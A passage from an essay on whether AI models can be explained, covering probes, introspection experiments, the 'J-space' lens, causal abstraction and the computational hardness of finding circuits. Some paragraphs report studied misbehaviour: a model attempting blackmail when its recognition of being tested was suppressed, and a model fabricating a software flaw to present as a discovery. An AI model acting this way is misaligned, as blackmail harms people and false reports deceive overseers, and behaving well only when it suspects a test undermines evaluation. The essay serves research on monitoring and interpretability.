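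### Giving up on the whole explanation

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He warned that models were becoming more powerful without becoming easier to understand, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*).

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was becoming more doubtful about complete explanations. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple *probes* at detecting harmful requests that differed from the training examples, and it decided to put less work into the autoencoders. A probe is a small formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect one thing, and it doesn't explain how the model works. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and earlier led the work on the network that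 adds modulo 113, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become a "big convert to probes".

By the end of the year the team had changed its general aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working on specific safety problems and measuring progress on practical test tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that someone is testing it, in which adding a pattern to the model's activations worked better than complex methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott had also argued against explaining models from their smallest parts upwards.

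Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He blames "all kinds of complexities and messiness" and sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

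Nanda's opinion deserves weight because he helped produce one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, but it concerns what people can achieve in practice. Even if a full explanation exists, his team could reasonably stop looking for it because the search would take too long or because simpler tools are sufficient. Other researchers have continued to pursue complete circuits, for instance by training weight-sparse transformers.

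Amodei's target is also more modest than a full explanation. A doctor can detect most diseases without knowing everything about the body, and researchers might similarly catch most faults in a model while much of it remains unexplained. Nanda and Amodei differ mainly over how reliable this detection can become. Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that their method would very likely miss important computations relevant to safety. The autoencoder results from 2026 measure how well features reproduce activations, not how often researchers find faults, so they don't show whether Anthropic is close to Amodei's target.

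### Telling a poor tool from a complicated model

Researchers can test a tool on something whose short description they already know. Zaher and colleagues did this, in effect, with their artificial shapes, each of which they had generated from a formula. Their autoencoders still left an error on the curved shapes, so an autoencoder can leave an error even when a short description exists. Similarly, the methods that Jonas and Kording borrowed from neuroscience failed to explain a well-understood chip.

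Nobody has the formula for a language model, so researchers have to compare different kinds of tools. If a new method described curved patterns directly and removed most of the remainder $\mathbf{r}$ without making the explanation longer, that would show that the autoencoder had been at fault. The explanation's length has to count because anyone can reduce the remainder to zero by including all the model's weights.

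If many unrelated methods of explaining a model all stopped at about the same error, and could reduce it only by making their explanations closer in size to the model, that would be evidence that the limit lies in the model rather than the methods. It would not be proof, because Chaitin's theorem prevents anyone from proving that a particular large network is close to its shortest description.

Researchers also need to know whether the model uses any of the remainder. They can test this by leaving it out and comparing the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from a random change of the same size. Zaher and colleagues cite work in which leaving it out did several times more damage, which suggests that the model does use some of it. Engels and colleagues, however, note that the difference disappeared in later studies that replaced the random change with one pointing from one real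 activation towards another, so the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

Researchers could test whether larger models are harder to explain by repeating Delisle and Tan's measurements on the Pythia models while letting the number of active features grow with the number of activations. If the unexplained share stayed level as the models got larger, the rise Delisle and Tan found would mostly reflect their limit of 64 features. If the share still rose, and kept rising with methods that can describe curves, that would be stronger evidence that larger models contain more that can't be described briefly.

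## What models can and cannot report about their own processing

Researchers can use language models to test Clune's comparison between people and machines. They can ask a model how it reached an answer and check its reply against its activations. Processing that a model cannot report is inscrutable to people only if people also fail to explain it by studying the model from outside.

### A wrong account of a simple sum

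Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, while the other worked out its last digit. Together they determine the answer, because the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 is 95.

When asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. Explanations like this are common in the text language models learn from, so Haiku could have produced one without any information about its own calculation. The people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies similarly gave reasons that an outsider would have guessed.

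So Haiku had a skill that it described wrongly, as we would expect from Clune's comparison. The researchers, however, could outline the skill in a few sentences.

This case is a single example from a 2024 model, so we can infer little from it about how often models are wrong about themselves. Haiku may also have interpreted the question as a request to explain the usual way to add. A stricter test needs a question whose answer is in the model's activations but nowhere in the text.

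### Planting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models can accurately report their internal states. Lindsey added the pattern of activations for a known concept to a model's activations, then compared the model's report of its internal state with what he had added. Models could sometimes notice the concept and name it correctly. According to Knowledge Atlas' notes on the paper, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the concept was added at the best layer and strength.

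A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a model that always claimed to notice something would never miss. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Suppose a model detects 20% of planted concepts, never raises a false alarm, and faces a planted concept in half of the trials. When it reports one, it is always right. When it reports nothing, the chance that a concept was there anyway is

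$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5} \approx 44\%$$

Such a model's silence would therefore be almost worthless as evidence about its internal state.

Models can also notice a planted concept more easily than they can identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open-source models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably name it, and their wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple". A model could therefore correctly report that something had changed but make up what it was.

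Training can improve models' reports about their own processing. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with seven billion weights that learned to report planted concepts. It correctly named "volcano", a concept that had not been planted during training. Macar and colleagues found that this ability was strongest in text predictors that had been further trained as assistants. Some failures to report may therefore come from gaps in training. But these experiments test whether a model can report a planted concept, not whether it can report the steps it uses to add two numbers.

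### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to separate what a model can report from the rest of its processing. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They define a *verbalizable representation* as a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to output a particular word, immediately or later, across many contexts.

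To find these patterns, they measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the activations at the last layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer, at the same or a later position. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over positions in 1,000 texts. The model contains a table of weights, $W_U$, that turns its final activations into a score for every word or piece of a word it can output. Multiplying this table by $J_\ell$ gives one pattern per word. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one sentence only by accident.

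The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. They use the term *J-space* for the activations that can be formed by combining a few such patterns, usually no more than 25 at a time.

The researchers chose the patterns for their effect on words, so their effect on reports is unsurprising. When Sonnet had to think of a sport and name it, replacing the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" changed the answer to rugby. The patterns' effect on reasoning that never appears in the text is more surprising. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet answered 8, and the pattern for "spider" was active although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet and 54% in the smaller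 Haiku 4.5.

A swap could succeed because the model represents "spider" in many places and the researchers happened to alter one of them. To check this, they used a separate method to obtain patterns for the hidden steps in 90 questions, then split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space typically made up 10–15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space activity at its original level. Most of what the model represented about the hidden step had little effect on the answer unless it passed through the J-space.

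### What happens outside the J-space

Much of what a model does seems not to depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Sonnet then answered French when asked which language a passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

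In another experiment, Sonnet read text with line breaks at a regular width. To continue the text properly, it had to keep track of how many characters each line contained. The researchers looked for numbers in the J-space during three tasks, and replaced any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. In one passage they found the following:

| Task | Number in the J-space | Effect of the replacement |
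|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Absent | Line breaks in the same place |
| State the length of a line | Present at 20 positions | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that length | Present at more positions | "F" becomes "S" |

The pattern was similar across 11 passages. Sonnet used the line length in every task, but the length entered the J-space only when Sonnet had to report it or work something out from it. Unlike Sonnet, people usually can't retrieve the details of such automatic processing on request.

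The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. This figure is a poor measure of how much of its processing the model can report, because variance measures the size of activations, not their importance.

When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position over a wide band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output, Sonnet failed almost every question with a hidden step. It still classified the sentiment of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before, but it did much worse at translating, summarizing and writing sonnets. A model can still do a good deal with most of its reportable concepts suppressed, though not everything people might call instinctive.

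The lens can also follow a calculation when the model outputs only the result. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out $(4+17)\times 2+7$, 21, then 42, then 49 became prominent at successively later layers. But the lens does not show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. If Opus adds by parallel paths, as Haiku did, it might be able to report the result of each addition but not the method.

### How outside experts judged the finding

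Anthropic studied its own models and invited outside experts to comment. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate responses.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that people become conscious only of information that enters a workspace these processes share. Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space result a landmark, but they list important differences from the brain, such as the near absence of self-sustaining activity. They also point to a similarity in self-report, since people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step reasoning and often invent accounts of the rest. The addition case suggests that language models may have the same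 limit, though Dehaene and Naccache say that this "isn't yet sufficiently documented".

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning while others are not. They are less sure that the available ones form a single workspace. The lens selects patterns for their influence on later words, so the patterns it finds may have little else in common. It can also miss concepts that have no single-word name. These objections matter more for theories of consciousness than for Clune's comparison, which depends only on a difference between what a model can and can't report.

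Neel Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced several results, including a weak version of the effect on verbal reports. They did not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes by his team or to a weaker model. For questions with a hidden step, swapping the pattern for the final answer worked better than swapping the one for the step. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the patterns for "France" and "Paris" are so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Sonnet and found that swapping the hidden step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda finds their evidence persuasive for Claude, but the replication does not establish how far the details apply to other models.

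### Reasoning on the page

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an account given afterwards, this text can affect the answer, because the model reads its own earlier words as it writes. Suppressing the J-space harmed Sonnet's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, evidently because the written steps replaced some of the computation that relied on the J-space. Nanda argues that current models have to write down intermediate results on the hardest tasks, because a single pass through the network allows only a limited number of consecutive steps. He expects written reasoning to become a less reliable way to monitor models as they become able to do more in one pass.

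Text that helps a model reach its answer can still leave out something that influenced the answer. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet in a fictional company where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In 71% of runs, its written reasoning stated that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. When the researchers suppressed patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", Sonnet mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180. Its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on recognising the test. This recognition could therefore have influenced Sonnet even in the unaltered runs where its reasoning mentioned no test. Nanda cautions that suppressing those patterns also makes the model less likely to write the words, and their absence from the text could itself change what the model does next.

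Another experiment resembles the studies of choice blindness, in which people justified a choice they had not made. Researchers asked Sonnet to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They later asked again, but began Sonnet's answer with the option it had rejected. Sonnet argued for that option in 88% of cases. It almost never defended a false statement inserted in the same way, so it was not just continuing whatever the researchers had written. Immediately after the inserted choice, the pattern for the word "BUT" was strongly active in the J-space, although the text contained no objection. Sonnet's arguments were therefore a poor guide to its earlier preference, but outsiders could detect a conflict by examining the J-space.

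In a more realistic task, Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't find a flaw in some software, so it inserted one and prepared to present it as a discovery. Researchers found that its internal patterns for "panic" and "fake" were active before any word about deception appeared in its text. This is a selected example, so it can't be used to estimate how often written reasoning omits something important.

Training may be able to bring a model's reports and its silent reasoning closer together. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write down ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions by showing it transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software fault and asking for a progress summary. Its average dishonesty score, where 0 is a full admission and 1 is an open lie, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the patterns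 for ethical words that had become more active, the score rose to 0.22. Training the model's reflections had therefore changed its behavior, largely through these reportable patterns.

### Unreported processing that outsiders have and have not explained

How Haiku adds numbers is the clearest case of processing that a model misreported and outsiders explained. Outsiders also had partial success with line lengths, finding that models use the count even when they have no number to report.

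Researchers have begun to explain how models report planted concepts. In one test, Sonnet reported such a concept 54% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues then switched off some of its attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. When they switched off the 1% of heads that were best at copying J-space patterns in the relevant layers, the rate fell to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

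Nanda's team found another possible case in Qwen. When the model read ambiguous sentences, patterns for Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" were active. Qwen normally recognised the pun in one of these sentences, "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the team suppressed those patterns, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Nanda calls the result preliminary because the team chose the prompts by hand and suppression may simply have damaged the model. If the result holds up, the model normally performs a step in interpretation without mentioning it.

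Gurnee and colleagues do not know what makes a piece of information enter the J-space. They also cannot tell whether the first third of the model's layers contains nothing reportable or whether their lens fails there, and they cannot make sense of the words it produces at some positions. Nanda adds that the lens mainly identifies what a model is keeping track of, and reveals much less about how the model computes it. So we may not know how a model arrived at a concept, even when it can report it. For example, Sonnet could report "spider", but the lens does not show how the model got there from "spins webs".

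The Spanish experiment is closer to what Clune called instinct. Sonnet continued the passage in fluent Spanish whatever the researchers did to its reportable concept of the language, and they did not identify the mechanism responsible. But they were only testing whether that mechanism depended on the J-space, so their results are not yet evidence that people cannot explain it.

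## Whether there is one right explanation and whether it can be found

Anyone who proposes a mechanism for Sonnet's fluent Spanish has to show that the model uses it. Researchers have proved some general results about whether the usual tests of such a claim can single out one explanation, and how much computation it takes to find one. Each result depends on assumptions that limit what it implies about trained networks.

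### Matching an algorithm to a network

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if each of its steps corresponds to some part of the network's activations, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the step. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues offer this idea as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

Suppose a language model has to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm would check whether the giver was named first or second, then answer with the other name. Kristi is named second, so the answer is "Juana". In "Tom and Ann found a coin. Tom gave it to", the giver is named first. If someone takes the value "first" from Tom's sentence and inserts it into the algorithm while it processes Juana's, the algorithm answers "Kristi".

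Researchers can do the same to the network by overwriting the activations that supposedly hold this value with those from Tom's sentence, then checking whether the network also switches to "Kristi". The share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. The test is demanding because a model that was merely good at English would never answer "Kristi" here.

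The value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply a mapping $\phi$ that rewrites the activations $\mathbf{h}$ as a new list of numbers, with certain places reserved for the value. They swap only those places and then reverse the mapping:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}\,[\phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{Juana}}),\ \phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{Tom}})]\big)$$

Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which in this test do little more than rotate the list, like turning the axes of a graph.

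### More than one explanation that passes

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that they found several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and a single circuit could have several interpretations. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), several algorithms could also be causally matched to one network, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the network's size.

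Some cases of multiple explanations are harmless. Suppose a neuron is active whenever at least one of two switches is on. One researcher reads high activation as "true" and says the neuron computes "at least one is on". Another reads it as "false" and says the neuron computes "both are off", so they disagree only about wording. A network may also contain two separate face detectors, either of which would be enough on its own. A search for circuits would find two correct answers, and the full explanation is that the network has both. Rival algorithms with different intermediate steps are a more serious problem, because at most one of them can describe what a given set of neurons does.

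Researchers disagree about whether the different circuits found for one task in a language model are functionally interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, changing the examples while keeping the task fixed produced different circuits, but these were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits it found were not. A single task can also involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different versions of one task sometimes shared few connections and worked poorly on each other's examples.

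*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' activations with values from other inputs.

In some cases the smallest explanation is unique. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined the task with the two names in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same design, which differed from one another only in their random starting point. Each model has 144 attention heads. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough for the task, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. These numbers depend partly on how well a set of heads has to perform to count as enough.

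### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs that task. The proof covers the kind of swap described above, in which every inserted value comes from some real input.

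It rests on five assumptions. The first is that the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as sentences can. The second is that no two inputs produce identical activations in any layer. The third is that in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output. The fourth is that the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps. The fifth is that the network gets the task right. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions, but acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

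The proof relies on every input producing distinct activations, which lets a complicated enough mapping identify the input from its activations. After a swap, the mapping can identify both inputs. The mapping, rather than the network, can then compute the algorithm's answer and turn the mixed activations into ones that make the network output it.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed in experiments that this can happen. They used a second neural network as the mapping and tried to match the algorithm for the two names to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the larger models had learned the task, but the researchers could match the algorithm to all of them. They could even match it almost perfectly to untrained models with random weights. An untrained model contains no method for choosing between Juana and Kristi, so the method must have come from the mapping.

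The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, and training may fail to find it. In a simpler task, the researchers could not match one of their three algorithms to the network under any mapping, and accuracy stayed near 50%. They suspect that the second network was too small. When they tested a mapping for the name task on names that were not in its training data, accuracy was low. A mapping that fails on new names has probably memorised its examples, so this kind of test can expose some false matches.

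This problem also came up in an older philosophical debate. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, under a loose enough definition of computation, every ordinary object carries out every simple computation, because someone can always pair the object's successive states with the computation's steps. Most people took the argument as a reason to tighten the definition, and few concluded that rocks compute.

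### Ways to narrow the choice

Researchers can make causal abstraction a stricter test by restricting the mapping, for example to linear functions. In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would expect if they were detecting something in the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned some of the task.

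The restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) stated that no pretrained large language model was known to encode a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such encoding in small networks trained to repeat sequences. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also mislead, because some link unrelated features in a way that imitates the step researchers are looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter mappings avoided some false matches but failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

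Another remedy is to prefer simpler explanations, counting the mapping as part of the explanation. If readers need a second large network to locate the algorithm in the first, the explanation may be hardly shorter than the first network's weights. This criterion fits another finding by Sutter and colleagues, that simpler and simpler mappings were enough for a near-perfect match as the largest model learned the name task. It was as if the network had started doing computation that the mapping had done before.

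It is less clear how much accuracy a researcher should give up for a simpler mapping. Sutter and colleagues see no principled answer and point out that researchers who used probes had the same dispute and never resolved it. No general method can guarantee finding the simplest account, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Researchers can still compare the lengths of two accounts they have, and a large difference may be enough to decide between them.

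Finally, some explanations are compatible because they describe a system at different levels. A microprocessor can be described accurately in terms of its instructions or its transistors. The rival accounts of networks that combine card shuffles also turned out to be partly compatible. But choosing a level can be difficult. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five language models and found that circuits made of whole components overlapped too much between tasks to isolate a mechanism for any one task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied too much between examples to describe the mechanism in general. A useful account might lie between these levels or use units of a different kind.

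### Why trying everything fails

Even if one explanation is clearly the best, somebody has to find it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* could also test every combination of the 14 most influential attention heads in each model, because 14 heads have only $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ subsets. Each extra component doubles the number, since it can be either in the subset or out of it. For 100 components there are

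$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

subsets. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. Language models have far more than 100 neurons.

A huge number of possibilities doesn't always make a problem hard. A pack of cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possible orders, but anyone can sort one in a few minutes. The difficulty depends on whether some method avoids most of the search. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a method that takes $n^3$ steps for a problem of size $n$ takes a million steps for a problem of size 100.

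For many problems, such as large sudoku puzzles, a computer can check a solution efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient method of finding one. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Most experts believe no efficient method for NP-hard problems exists, but nobody has proved it.

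### The cost of explaining one answer

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this theory to compare kinds of models that take a list of yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no answer. As *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) summarises their approach, a model counts as interpretable if a computer can find explanations of it efficiently.

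A mortgage scorecard might give 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings and 1 for a long tenancy, and approve anyone with at least 4. An applicant with all three scores 6. Losing the job is the smallest change that would reverse the decision, since it leaves 3 points. A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. The job and savings together are a sufficient reason, with 5 points, and so are the job and tenancy, with 4. No single fact is enough, so the applicant has two equally short and correct explanations.

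A scorecard like this is a single-layer network. Barceló and colleagues compared such networks with decision diagrams, which include decision trees, and with networks that have several layers:

| Question | Decision diagram | Single-layer network | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the answer? | Efficient | Efficient | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Efficient | Harder still |
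| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Efficient | Efficient | Hard |
| How many ways of filling in the missing facts give "yes"? | Efficient | Harder still | Harder still |

"Hard" means an efficient method would also solve every problem in NP. Experts believe the questions marked "harder still" could not be solved efficiently even with instant answers to NP problems. The smallest change is easy to find in a scorecard because each fact contributes separately, so a computer can rank the facts by their points. In a multilayer network, the effect of one fact can depend on many others, so no such ranking works in general. Under a further unproven assumption, Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change gets harder as certain networks get deeper, for instance from six layers to 36.

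The results support the common view that multilayer networks are harder to explain than trees and scorecards. But the table also shows that computational difficulty and inscrutability are different things. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, a model people choose because they can read it. Anyone can follow the branches that led to a decision and list the facts they tested. That list is a sufficient reason, though perhaps not the smallest. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive. Their questions also relate inputs to outputs, so answering them would not reveal the steps in between.

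### The cost of finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of the circuit-finding problem for the kind of multilayer network that also forms part of a transformer. One version is to find a circuit of at most a given size that gives the network's answer when everything else is switched off. This is NP-complete for a single input. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder, which may help explain why circuits that work on a researcher's examples often fail on others.

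The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, if a circuit close to the smallest size is good enough, or if the method only has to succeed with high probability. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the network's answer is also NP-complete, and so is finding a small set whose activations, copied from a run on another input, would make the network give that input's answer.

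Some useful questions are easy to answer. For example, a computer can efficiently find neurons that respond to every face in one set of pictures and to nothing in another, because it can check each neuron separately. But Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor shows that such a response may reveal little about what a part does.

A *quasi-minimal* circuit, as Adolfi and colleagues call it, is also easy to find. It gives the right answer for one input and contains at least one known neuron that it can't do without. Suppose a network has 100 neurons and gives a different answer when all of them are off. If we switch them off one at a time, in any order, the answer must change at some point. The neurons that were still on just before the first change form the circuit, and the circuit can't do without the neuron whose removal changed the answer. This takes at most 100 tests instead of $10^{30}$,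 but the circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful.

Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time if doing so has little effect on behaviour, mostly finds circuits of this sort. That would explain why it sometimes gives interesting results even though it runs too fast to be solving the hard problem.

### Hard in the worst case

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that if P does not equal NP, as most experts believe, no efficient method works for every network, but one might still work for most of the networks people train. The proofs can use very unusual networks. For example, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses networks built to encode logic puzzles to prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether a network can produce a given output.

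Training is a useful comparison. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden neurons and one output has any weights that label a set of examples correctly. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, so the cases that make training hard in theory have not stopped it from working in practice.

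Circuit-finding could turn out the same way. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes finding circuits easier, though they think the evidence so far is against this, because current methods often give inconsistent or unfaithful results. Better methods might change that. Because some of the problems are NP-complete, researchers can also translate them into logic puzzles and use programs that solve many large puzzles of this kind well, though success isn't guaranteed.

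Theorists have also shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone could deliberately build a network with a property that no efficient inspection would reveal. This is not evidence that ordinary training produces such networks.

### Which kind of inscrutability follows

The uniqueness results provide little support for inscrutability in principle, because having too many acceptable explanations is different from having none. They do show that people who rely on weak tests may be unable, in practice, to tell which algorithm a network uses. To show that this limit applies to any mind, someone would have to find contradictory accounts that remain equally faithful and equally short after every possible intervention. Neither Méloux and colleagues nor Sutter and colleagues have shown that such accounts exist for a large trained network. Even if there are such accounts, there might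 be no further fact about which one is right for anyone to discover.

If the experts are right about NP, the hardness results limit AIs as well as people in practice, because no computer can efficiently find the smallest circuit in every network. But the circuit exists, and a mind with unlimited time could find it by trying every subset. Whether this counts as essential opacity, in Humphreys's sense, depends on whether limited computing time is part of an agent's nature. A deliberately constructed network would be inscrutable in a narrower way, because its builder would know about the property that everyone else had missed.

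## Whether people could understand the explanation

Even if someone finds a faithful account of a network's algorithm that is much shorter than its weights, people might be unable to understand it. The network would then have a full explanation but be inscrutable to everyone. Philosophers disagreed about whether this is possible long before anyone trained a large neural network.

### Minds that are closed to some truths

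The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Reflections on Language* (1975), distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond human abilities. He argues that children can learn a language from little evidence because their biology restricts them to certain kinds of grammar, and that the same restriction would stop them from learning a language of a very different kind. Chomsky thinks the ability to form scientific theories works similarly, so whatever makes people good at finding some theories also prevents them from finding others. One of his examples is rats, which can learn many mazes but not one in which they have to turn right at every prime-numbered junction.

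The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea more exact in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are closed to electrons, even though electrons are real. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. They become acquainted with experience only through introspection and with neurons only by studying the brain, and neither method leads to the link. A trained network could similarly depend on a concept that no human could form.

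A finite brain surely has some limits, but it doesn't follow that the algorithms of trained networks lie beyond them, and this is the weakest step in the argument. McGinn's case about consciousness depends on the claim that each of our sources of knowledge misses something. Researchers who study a network can read and alter every number in it, so a defender of closure would need a different argument. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett also objected to the comparison with animals, because a monkey can't even understand the question about electrons. People can at least ask how a network recognises faces.

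### Minds that can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch (2011) takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity*, the view that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapted for neural networks. He holds that people can understand anything that can be explained. One of his arguments relies on the theory of computation, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
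2. Thinking is a kind of computation, and human beings can carry out any computation with the help of pencil and paper.
3. So another mind could surpass the human mind only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with tools.
4. So people can understand whatever any other mind can understand.

The last step is the weakest, because carrying out a program is different from understanding it. Someone who worked through AlexNet's arithmetic by hand could produce the right label for a photograph and might learn nothing about how the network recognises it. Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a program, and that people need to run that program rather than the network's. But if most of the program for understanding has to stay on paper because it doesn't fit in anyone's head, it is doubtful that the person running it understands the network.

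Deutsch also allows people unlimited time, which matters a good deal in practice. An explanation a thousandth the size of a terabyte of weights would be a gigabyte of text, or about 170 million words. Reading it once, at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, would take almost four years, and nobody would remember it all. A scientific community could divide it into specialities, as physiologists do with the body, but no single person would understand the whole.

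No experiment could easily settle the dispute. If people fail to learn a concept, a follower of Deutsch can blame the teaching, and if they succeed, a follower of McGinn can say that this concept happened to be one humans can understand. Experiments can still show how much people can understand in particular cases.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

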